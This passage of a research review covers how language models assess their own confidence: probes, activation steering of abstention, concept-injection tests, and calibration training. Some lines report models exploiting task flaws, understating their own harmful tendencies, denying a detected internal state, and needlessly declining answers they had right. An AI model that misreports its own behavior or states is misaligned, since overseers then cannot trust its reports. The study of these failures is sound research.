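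Explanations can also be used to look for privileged access. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors.

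The team then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had reached the same decision. The share of errors removed fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The other three families fell by similar amounts. A model's own explanation was more useful in every family, but an unrelated model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of the difference may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering, although Gemma 3, which doesn't write any, still had an advantage. The unrelated models were also at a disadvantage because they were explaining their own decisions and had no record of the other model's behavior. Between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations led every predictor that read them to guess wrong.

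Tests of newer models provide no better evidence of broad self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or exploit flaws in a task. The researchers then measured how well each source of predictions correlated with the models' behavior across nine evaluations.

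| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself with only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

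Asking a model about its own behavior was no more informative than asking it about AI agents in general. Models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic agent. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own past results, another model that saw the same results predicted the first model's behavior more accurately. Training in the style of Binder and colleagues improved self-prediction on the kinds of question used in training, but the gains didn't generalize broadly. The training also changed the behavior the model was being trained to predict.

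In the one evaluation of the nine that measured capability, models had to predict which subjects they would do well in. A model's results correlated at 0.83 with other models' results, but at only 0.43 with its own predictions made after seeing the questions. Models' strong and weak subjects are so similar that little variation is left for self-knowledge to explain. This supports using outside records to estimate accuracy by subject, but it is weaker evidence for using them on individual questions where models differ.

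Blandfort and Pawar suggest why models might succeed at the narrow task and fail at the broad one. While a network reads a prompt, its internal states may already represent what it is about to say, so training can connect a report to those states. No single run of the network represents how the model behaves across hundreds of prompts. If that is right, a model could learn to report its uncertainty about one person's birthday and still be unable to report how often it gets birthdays wrong. Someone would have to calculate that error rate from graded answers.

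## Experiments on confidence signals inside the model

If a probe can predict a model's errors from its hidden states, those states contain information about the errors, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the signal inside the model and see whether its behavior changes.

The usual method is activation steering. A property such as confidence often corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, a pattern in which some activations rise while others fall. Researchers find this direction by comparing activations from high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then add it to the activations while the model works on new questions. If the model then declines fewer questions, something along that direction influences its decision to answer.

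A model can also hold information that has no visible effect on its output. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), probes could detect a representation of the audience's expertise in the activations, but steering along the direction the probes found didn't change the model's behavior. The model might still use the information at another layer or in another form, but a successful probe alone doesn't show that it does.

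### Probes that predict correctness

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used the activations at the first token of a model's answer to predict whether the answer was correct. They tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and reported a prediction accuracy of about 75%. How good 75% is depends on the model, as their results on trivia questions show.

| Model | Always predicting the more common result | Asking the model to rate its answer | Probe of the first token's hidden states |
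|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 70% | 79% | 76% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 59% | 60% | 68% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 62% | 63% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 76% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 73% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57% | 65% | 75% |

The two LLaMA 2 models' ratings of their own answers were almost useless, although probes detected information about correctness in the models' hidden states. For LLaMA 3 8B, asking the model to rate its answers worked slightly better than using the probe. Some of the probes' success could come from cues in the question.

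Probes also work on reasoning models, which write out long solutions and often reach several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states at the end of each stretch of reasoning that contained an answer. When the training and test problems came from the same dataset, AUROC was mostly above 0.7 and exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition. The results for an 8-billion-parameter model on other datasets were mixed. Each cell below gives the AUROC, with the ECE in parentheses.

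| Training problems | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (harder mathematics) | AIME | KnowLogic (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probe trained on school mathematics did little better than chance on logic problems. The probe trained on logic ranked AIME answers about as well as one trained on AIME, but its confidence was off by an average of 31 percentage points. Recalibration could fix the logic probe's confidence on AIME, but not the school-mathematics probe's ranking on logic problems.

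Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model once confidence in an intermediate answer was high enough. This cut the text the model generated by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. They conclude that reasoning models contain information about correctness but don't use it efficiently. Here an external layer used that information instead, reading the model's internal state to decide when to stop.

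### From confidence to abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their own confidence. The team gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B about 1,000 factual questions with four options each. At first the models had to answer. The team measured confidence in two ways. The first was the probability of the chosen option, recalibrated on other questions. The second was the model's own rating of its answer, which it was shown again, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

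The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining, which the models were told to choose if they saw no clearly correct answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence before the option was added predicted which ones it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. This is good evidence against the idea that GPT-4o just declined questions that looked hard. Wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 63.7% to 30.0%, so GPT-4o gave up about 34 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 23 wrong ones.

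The four models may also not be typical. The team tested a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions.

The third phase was the intervention. The team chose questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and subtracted the average low-confidence activations from the average high-confidence ones. Using only correct answers kept differences in accuracy out of the comparison. They then added the resulting vector *v* to the activations *r* at a single layer while Gemma answered 500 new questions:

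$$\tilde r = r + \alpha v$$

A positive α raises confidence and a negative one lowers it. Gemma declined to answer about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

Accuracy changed much less. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right under the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering. Per hundred questions, it gave about 20 right and 14 wrong answers with low-confidence steering, and 50 right and 43 wrong with high-confidence steering. Only about half of the roughly 60 extra answers were right. Steering applies the same push to every question, so it mainly changes how willing the model is to answer and can't improve its sense of which answers to withhold.

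Kumaran and colleagues then estimated how steering changed abstention. About 67% of the effect came from redistributed confidence, in which probability moved from the abstain option to one of the real answers. Another 26% came from a policy shift, a change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer. When they controlled for question difficulty, redistributed confidence accounted for 71% of the effect.

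The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The team measured redistributed confidence by how far the best real answer gained on the option to abstain. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained whenever abstaining was the most probable option. The measured cause is therefore nearly the same as the outcome. The team had also used the gap between these options to select the questions for the steering vector. A vector that only encoded "choose option five" could produce much the same result. The predictions from the second phase avoid this problem because the team measured confidence before the models could abstain.

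In the fourth phase, the team told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, though they didn't follow the instruction exactly. Their earlier confidence helped predict whether they abstained at a given threshold.

| Model | Right answers when it had to answer | Questions declined when free to abstain | Threshold at which it declined half the time, if 80% confident |
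|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 67% |

A model that followed the instruction would have 80% in the last column. GPT-4o was far more cautious and often declined to answer when its confidence was well above the threshold. The prompt's wording also mattered. The original prompt had almost no effect on Gemma, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most at the 100% threshold. A short script that compared the recalibrated probability with the threshold would have followed the rule exactly. The experiment shows that models can use their confidence to control their behavior, but that software can apply a given threshold more reliably.

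### What stated confidence measures

The models' ratings of their own answers predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. Yet the ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the team accounted for token probabilities. The ratings must therefore contain information about what a model will do that is largely unrelated to whether its answer is right.

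In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had a model answer a question and rate its confidence, without telling it that it would later have to make a decision. Kumaran then showed it the answer again and had it choose between showing that answer to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". Across eight combinations of model and dataset, ratings on the ten-step scale predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02.

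If a model withholds every answer it rates below some cutoff, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, even if they are sincere but inaccurate estimates of correctness. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's decision but was barely related to correctness. Kumaran concludes that a rating mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer. Four reasoning models showed the same gap between predicting decisions and predicting correctness.

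Other experiments have located part of the mechanism behind confidence ratings. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steering at a position just after the answer raised or lowered the model's rating, while steering at the next position had no effect. None of the answers contained words such as "maybe", so the steering vector didn't simply represent hedging language. Kumaran found that steering Gemma 4 along a direction associated with its ratings also changed its later decisions about whether to show or withhold answers.

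These results complicate the goal of faithful uncertainty, because a rating of 90% could accurately reflect a model's readiness to commit to an answer but poorly match how often it would give that answer again.

### A signal shared between tasks

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* examines whether a model has a general sense of uncertainty or a separate rule for each situation, such as giving lower confidence ratings to questions about obscure people. It identifies directions in the model's activations that track how uncertain the model is between the options in a factual multiple-choice question. It then tests whether the same directions are involved in other datasets and tasks.

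The directions carried over to new datasets, to the model's stated confidence, and to delegation, in which the model decides whether to hand a question to someone else. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated. This supports a shared signal, since a rule specific to multiple-choice questions probably wouldn't affect delegation.

Removing the directions, known as ablation, tests whether a decision depends on them, whereas steering shows that they are enough to change it. Ablation had weaker effects that varied between tasks, so the model may have other ways to decide when to delegate. Perhaps it represents uncertainty in several places or also uses cues in the question. How it expressed uncertainty also depended on the task.

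### Games that reward self-knowledge

Ackerman tested 17 models from seven companies with two games based on the opt-out test used with animals. Unlike steering, these games don't require access to a model's activations.

In the Delegate Game, a model works with a simulated teammate. It first answers 50 questions and learns how often the teammate is right. For each new question, it then chooses whether to answer or delegate to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. Ackerman had already recorded each model's answers to all the questions, so the results show whether a model delegated the questions it would have got wrong.

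A model could also do well by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations to measure the relationship that remained after accounting for each question's features and estimated difficulty. The strongest were about 0.3 to 0.5, and even 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the remaining variation. The effect was inconsistent across sets of questions, and many models relied heavily on how hard a question looked. Newer models generally did better. Some tended not to delegate at all, which Ackerman attributes to their later training, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks a confidence signal.

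The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its answer could always avoid repeating it. As a control, Ackerman told the model that its response had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, but some of them could have done so by answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an effect on both sets of questions that such strategies couldn't explain.

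Ackerman concludes that the models have limited but real metacognition. The games can't completely rule out that the models relied on cues in the questions, or on facts about their own abilities learned in training, but they add evidence that models can act on their uncertainty in unfamiliar situations. Because the correlations are modest, a developer shouldn't rely on this ability alone to decide which questions a model hands over.

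### Injected concepts

Researchers have also tested whether models can detect changes to their activations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a test that Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares to "targeted digital neurosurgery". Lindsey told a model that a researcher might inject a thought into its mind. On some trials, Lindsey then added a pattern representing a concept to the model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. The concepts included "bread" and "all caps text", according to IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*.

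Claude sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 20%, and that some versions of the model often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. Very strong injections left the model fixated on the concept. Lindsey's paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

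Later experiments have given conflicting evidence about what the models detect. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's original test, often reported injections in these trials too. Even when the models could answer "injected thought", "manipulated prompt" or "no intervention", they couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. They may therefore have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they suspect training could teach models to make the distinction.

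*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports signs that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could detect an injected concept and partly identify it. The model denied the injection, but its activations contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Giving it accurate information about how introspection in language models could work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its responses also contained more information about which of nine concepts was present, up from 0.61 bits to 1.05. A general sense that something was unusual would give none, but perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally common, so the model was far from reliable.

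In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated several of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. A few companies hold the strongest candidates for real introspection, and outside researchers can't examine them directly.

Kulveit's finding is the most useful one for confidence because it shows that a model's words can leave out information that its activations contain. If the same is true of uncertainty, a better prompt might bring it out, or a probe could read it directly. Apart from that finding, concept injection tests reveal little about calibrated confidence, since they don't measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model might also detect an injected thought about bread, which is out of place in an unrelated task, but miss its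 own doubt about a birthday, which is an ordinary part of answering the question.

### Confident errors and the limits of control

A confidence signal can control a model's behavior and still fail to flag confident errors such as the Saskatoon one. This is the main objection to treating the steering experiments as evidence that metacognition makes models reliable.

Kumaran and colleagues' results give the objection some support. They trained a probe to predict whether Gemma was right from its activations just before it answered, and the AUROC peaked at 0.59. After they removed what the model's two confidence measures could explain, the rest of the probe's signal predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). Other information in the same activations predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, but the team couldn't identify it. A better probe might find more knowledge of correctness,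 but this one detected no hidden awareness of errors that influenced Gemma's decision to abstain.

Defenders of metacognition can reply that a warning signal doesn't have to catch every error to be useful. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, all with high confidence. Of its 40 wrong answers, 25 have low confidence and 15 have high confidence. Declining to answer whenever its confidence is low would cut its errors from 40 to 15 without losing any right answers. Confidence in real models separates right answers from wrong ones much less cleanly, but better training might improve that. Even in this example, identifying the 15 confident errors would take outside evidence.

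## Experiments that train self-assessment or damage knowledge

Steering makes a model more or less likely to answer, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to tell which answers are wrong. Training might, if it rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. Researchers can also test whether confidence depends on knowledge by damaging what a model knows and checking whether its confidence falls.

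### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks, and much of the training for reasoning, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues show that declining to answer is never the best choice under this scheme, however uncertain the model is. "I don't know" always earns 0, while at least one answer has some chance of earning 1. A model that abstains when uncertain will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

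This kind of scoring can also erase the signal that resampling measures. Suppose a model asked for someone's birthday gives one date 40% of the time and two others 30% of the time each, and these percentages match each date's chance of being right. On average, it is right 34% of the time. Training for accuracy pushes it to always give the first date, which would raise this to 40%. That date would still have only a 40% chance of being right, but a script that sampled 20 answers would get the same date every time and report complete confidence.

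GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries out answers and learns from their scores. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that even well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident after this training.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question's instructions, such as telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. For a target *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the opening section's threshold formula solved for the penalty. A single model that is told the penalty could adapt and do best at every target, whereas without that information a cautious model will do best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Kalai and colleagues want to add these targets to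 popular benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests, because the popular benchmarks would still reward guessing if only new tests were added.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A confidence target only tests whether the model's chance of being right is above *t*. Damani and colleagues reward the model for estimating the chance itself. In their method, called RLCR, a model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states its confidence *q*. It earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier score, which is the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

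$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the reward rises until *q* reaches *p* and then falls. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 95% earns 0.24.

At *q* = *p* the expected reward is *p*², so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other scores that reward accurate probabilities don't guarantee this. With a logarithmic penalty, the model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and earn 0. That would exceed the expected reward for an honest attempt whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty can't exceed 1.

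Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) achieved an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). In mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

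The improvement in ranking on HotpotQA was less impressive. RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, while the answer probabilities of the model trained only on correctness had an AUROC of 0.72. Those probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, but anyone with graded answers could have recalibrated them from outside the model.

RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar tasks. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the method on more models and compared it with an external estimator, a separate model trained to predict whether answers are right. The table shows Lee and Lee's results for two models trained on mathematics. It also shows Damani and colleagues' results for HotpotQA and the better calibrated of their two external classifiers.

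| Model and training questions | Source of confidence | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, familiar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | External classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| | The model, after RLCR | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | External estimator | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| | The model, after RLCR | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
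| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | External estimator | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| | The model, after RLCR | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In mathematics, the external estimators ranked familiar answers better than the models did. On unfamiliar tasks, the models' own confidence did better in all three comparisons, although neither did much better than guessing for Qwen2.5-7B after it was trained on mathematics. We should expect this pattern if self-monitoring carries over to new topics better than outside prediction does.

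However, each external estimator was trained on one model's answers to one kind of question. Xiao and colleagues' predictor, trained on eight models' answers, ranked answers well on a new dataset, so broader training data might close the gap. The two sources also scored different answers, because the external estimators were used with models trained only on correctness.

Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may transfer better because the network that solves a problem can use the same internal representations to judge its answer. Their results with a simple probe give this idea little support. The probe used the last layer of the model trained only on correctness, and its AUROC was 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 on unfamiliar tasks. Information about correctness may have been present in a form that this probe couldn't detect, or it may only develop when a model trains on confidence.

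RLCR can also reduce accuracy. In theory the Brier term doesn't lower it, but the theorem describes the best possible outcome of training, which a real model may not reach. When Lee and Lee trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy in mathematics was 59.5% with rewards for correctness alone and 52.1% with RLCR. Their own method, RL-ARC, raised accuracy to 56.7% and lowered ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.28 to 0.19.

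RL-ARC has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalizes high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any gap between the two values when the answer is right. These penalties reward the model for understating its confidence in the answer. If both have the same weight as the Brier term, the model scores best by stating 40% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so lowering stated confidence in general could explain much of the improvement in ECE. The Llama model's AUROC on those tasks was 0.64 with either method.

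### What trained confidence follows

Liu and colleagues note in their survey of metacognition that it is still unclear how training shapes self-assessment. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examined what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. The study used ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. It measured a model's accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option.

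They trained each model to predict this number before answering. A linear probe read the prediction from the end of the network, and light fine-tuning adapted the network itself. The test questions came from categories not covered in training, such as ophthalmology in medicine and easy multiplication in arithmetic.

Training raised the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. Some of the gain may come from how the team collected the predictions, because the untrained models wrote a percentage while the trained ones answered through the probe. Training also left the networks unable to answer questions, so each predictor was a separate network that started as a copy of the original model. This makes it closer to an external layer than to a model that monitors itself while answering.

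Yax and colleagues then tested whether the predictions followed accuracy or output consistency. They measured consistency from the entropy *H* of the model's probabilities over the *M* options, which is higher the more evenly the probabilities are spread:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives 97% probability to a wrong one and 1% to each of the others. The entropy is about 0.168 and log 4 is about 1.386, so consistency is about 0.88, although accuracy is 0.01.

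| Probabilities over four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on a wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

A predictor that followed consistency would give the same confidence in the first two cases. Qwen3.5-9B came close to this on medical questions from new categories, where its trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, though its actual accuracy was often lower.

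In arithmetic, by contrast, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This is probably because the test questions closely resembled the training questions, which included easy addition and harder multiplication. When the team tested the arithmetic-trained predictors on science and medicine, their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the datasets, the further in meaning a question was from the training questions, the more closely confidence tended to follow consistency.

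Consistency is a sensible fallback because models are usually right when they give one option nearly all the probability. A predictor that can't recognize the exceptions should still predict high accuracy in these cases, so it makes its worst mistakes on confident errors.

The course of training fits this explanation. Early in training, the predictors learned to follow consistency. In science and medicine, they later learned how accurate the model was on individual training questions, but this didn't help on new categories. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* proposes that models already have a weak ability to evaluate their own uncertainty, and that training connects that ability to their confidence reports. This could explain why predictors learn to follow consistency so quickly.

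Yax and colleagues also checked whether the probe was just picking up the answer probabilities that the network computes from its last layer, by retraining the models with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation with accuracy was lower, at 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency in science and medicine. In arithmetic, confidence no longer followed accuracy much more closely than it followed consistency.

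They describe following consistency as first-person metacognition because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare following accuracy to the third-person knowledge of an observer who has seen how the model does on particular topics. Only the first-person signal carried over to unfamiliar topics.

Confidence training can aim for faithful uncertainty or calibration. Faithful uncertainty means that a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer. If the model that put 97% on a wrong option drew 20 more answers, nearly all would repeat the mistake, so a faithful model would say it was almost certain. Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy, so the model should report lower confidence if answers like this one are often wrong. In these experiments, training on graded answers taught the models to detect the difference between consistency and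 accuracy only on questions close to the ones they had trained on.

External systems can supply both signals. Software with access to the option probabilities can compute consistency directly, without training. Measuring consistency on open-ended questions requires many samples, so a trained model could save computation by estimating it in one pass. A record of past mistakes gives an outside predictor the same information about accuracy on familiar topics. Neither approach can recognize a confident error on a new topic unless something else distinguishes it from a right answer.

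The same limit may explain why, when Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess misbehavior in 2025, the training carried over poorly to hallucinations. A model may be unable to tell its false beliefs from its true ones.

### Training for faithful uncertainty

If consistency is the signal that transfers best, training a model to report it should also transfer well. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called RLMF. For each question, a model writes 32 responses and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. A second model checks how well each sentence agrees with other responses, which gives an estimate of the first model's intrinsic confidence. The reward depends mainly on how closely the stated scores match this estimate, with further terms for correctness,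 calibration and format.

The metacognitive part is an extra prediction. The model estimates what share of its confidence scores are faithful, and the system compares this estimate with the actual share, counting a score as faithful if it is within 0.1 of the measured confidence:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

When a response is more faithful than the average for its question, the system multiplies the learning signal for faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. The model therefore learns more from such a response if it also judged the response accurately.

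The team trained models on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about often obscure people and works, and tested them on ten datasets. In the table, a faithfulness of 1 is perfect, and a model whose stated confidence was unrelated to its intrinsic confidence would score 0.5. The Brier score measures how far intrinsic confidence is from correctness, so lower is better.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
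|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Same rewards without *Z* | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Same rewards without *Z* | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF made both models much more faithful, and neither scored below 0.81 on any of the ten datasets. Training on other datasets instead of PopQA, including one of mathematics problems, gave average scores of 0.80 or 0.81. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to hedge when uncertain, scored 0.61 and 0.70. Training can therefore match a model's words to its internal confidence more closely than prompting did for much larger models.

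The evidence of transfer is weakened by a step before RLMF, in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on responses to questions from all ten datasets, with the measured confidence attached to each sentence. The step was meant to teach the format, but it also showed the models examples of their intrinsic confidence on every kind of task. This fine-tuning can't explain the whole result, because Qwen3-8B also received it when trained without *Z*, and its faithfulness then ranged from 0.75 on PopQA to 0.20 on a test of hallucination detection.

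It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from self-assessment. If a model predicts that 90% of its scores are faithful when only 40% are, *Z* is still 0.75, so the learning signal grows by a factor of 1.75, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Most of the change is therefore extra weight on faithful responses, whether or not the model judged them well, and that extra weight alone might explain part of the improvement.

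RLMF takes a lot of compute, with each training run using six GPUs. It also uses external components, because the training signal comes from resampling and a second model's judgments. To produce natural hedges such as "probably", the team passed the finished scores to another language model, which rewrote the answers. Faithfulness barely changed, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. The full system is therefore a hybrid in which the trained model estimates its own consistency and an external model chooses the wording.

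Greater faithfulness didn't always make intrinsic confidence more accurate. Llama's Brier score was better without *Z* (0.20) than with it (0.26), but Qwen's was better with it.

### Confidence after damage to knowledge

If confidence follows knowledge, it should fall when a model loses knowledge. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* tests this by comparing models weakened in several ways: some are smaller, some have partly degraded memory, some have their reasoning cut short, and some are quantized, meaning their weights are stored less precisely. It also tests models that answer from supplied evidence.

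The study found narrow ranges of damage in which models lost much of their ability but stayed highly confident. Models with similar accuracy could also differ greatly in calibration and overconfidence, depending on where their ability came from. Partial or outdated memory caused much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or reliance on supplied evidence.

Partial memory could have this effect if damage removes the right answer but leaves a wrong one. Suppose a model gives 90% to the right answer, 8% to a rival, and 1% to each of two others. If damage removes only the right answer and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion, the rival rises to 80%, and the model usually gives the same wrong answer. A model that had never learned anything about the question might spread its probability evenly, a clear sign of ignorance.

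A model's knowledge can become wrong without being damaged, because the world changes after training. A model that learned who held an office before an election may keep giving the old name as consistently as when it was right. Its confidence still accurately reflects what it learned. A current source can reveal the error, whereas more samples from the model would probably repeat it.

Evidence can also move a model's confidence in the right direction, as the relevant article did in Kadavath and colleagues' rodeo example. Together, these results are mixed on whether confidence follows knowledge, because confidence may stay high when a model loses the right answer and keeps a plausible wrong one.

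This weakens the case for relying on self-monitoring alone, but it also creates a problem for external recalibration. A correction fitted to one version of a model may not suit another, even if both answer the same share of questions correctly. A developer who quantizes a model to make it cheaper to run would need to grade some of the new version's answers before trusting the old correction.

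## Experiments on deciding when to search

A confidence estimate too rough to show to users may still be good enough for deciding when to search. In adaptive retrieval, a system searches only when it is likely to need outside information. The decision can be based on the model's own uncertainty or on a feature of the question, such as how famous the person in it is. Comparing these two approaches tests the claim that a model must monitor itself to decide when to use its tools.

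Unnecessary searches waste time and can also spoil answers that a model would have got right from memory. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered 500 questions from Natural Questions. It got 44.6% right from memory and 49.6% right when it always read Wikipedia passages first. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) reused these answers and reports that a perfect trigger, which searches only when the model would otherwise be wrong, would have scored 60.8%. This implies that searching corrected 81 wrong answers and spoiled 56 right ones.

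A model that could identify all of its wrong answers with certainty could reach 60.8% without any information about the search engine, because searching can't make a wrong answer worse. With only a rough estimate of its own accuracy, it would also need an estimate of how likely a search is to help.

### Simple scores against complex pipelines

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods on six datasets, using 500 questions from each. Eight of the methods were published systems for adaptive retrieval. The other 27 were general estimates of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the model's token probabilities or the similarity of several sampled answers. A small classifier turned each estimate into a decision to search once or not at all.

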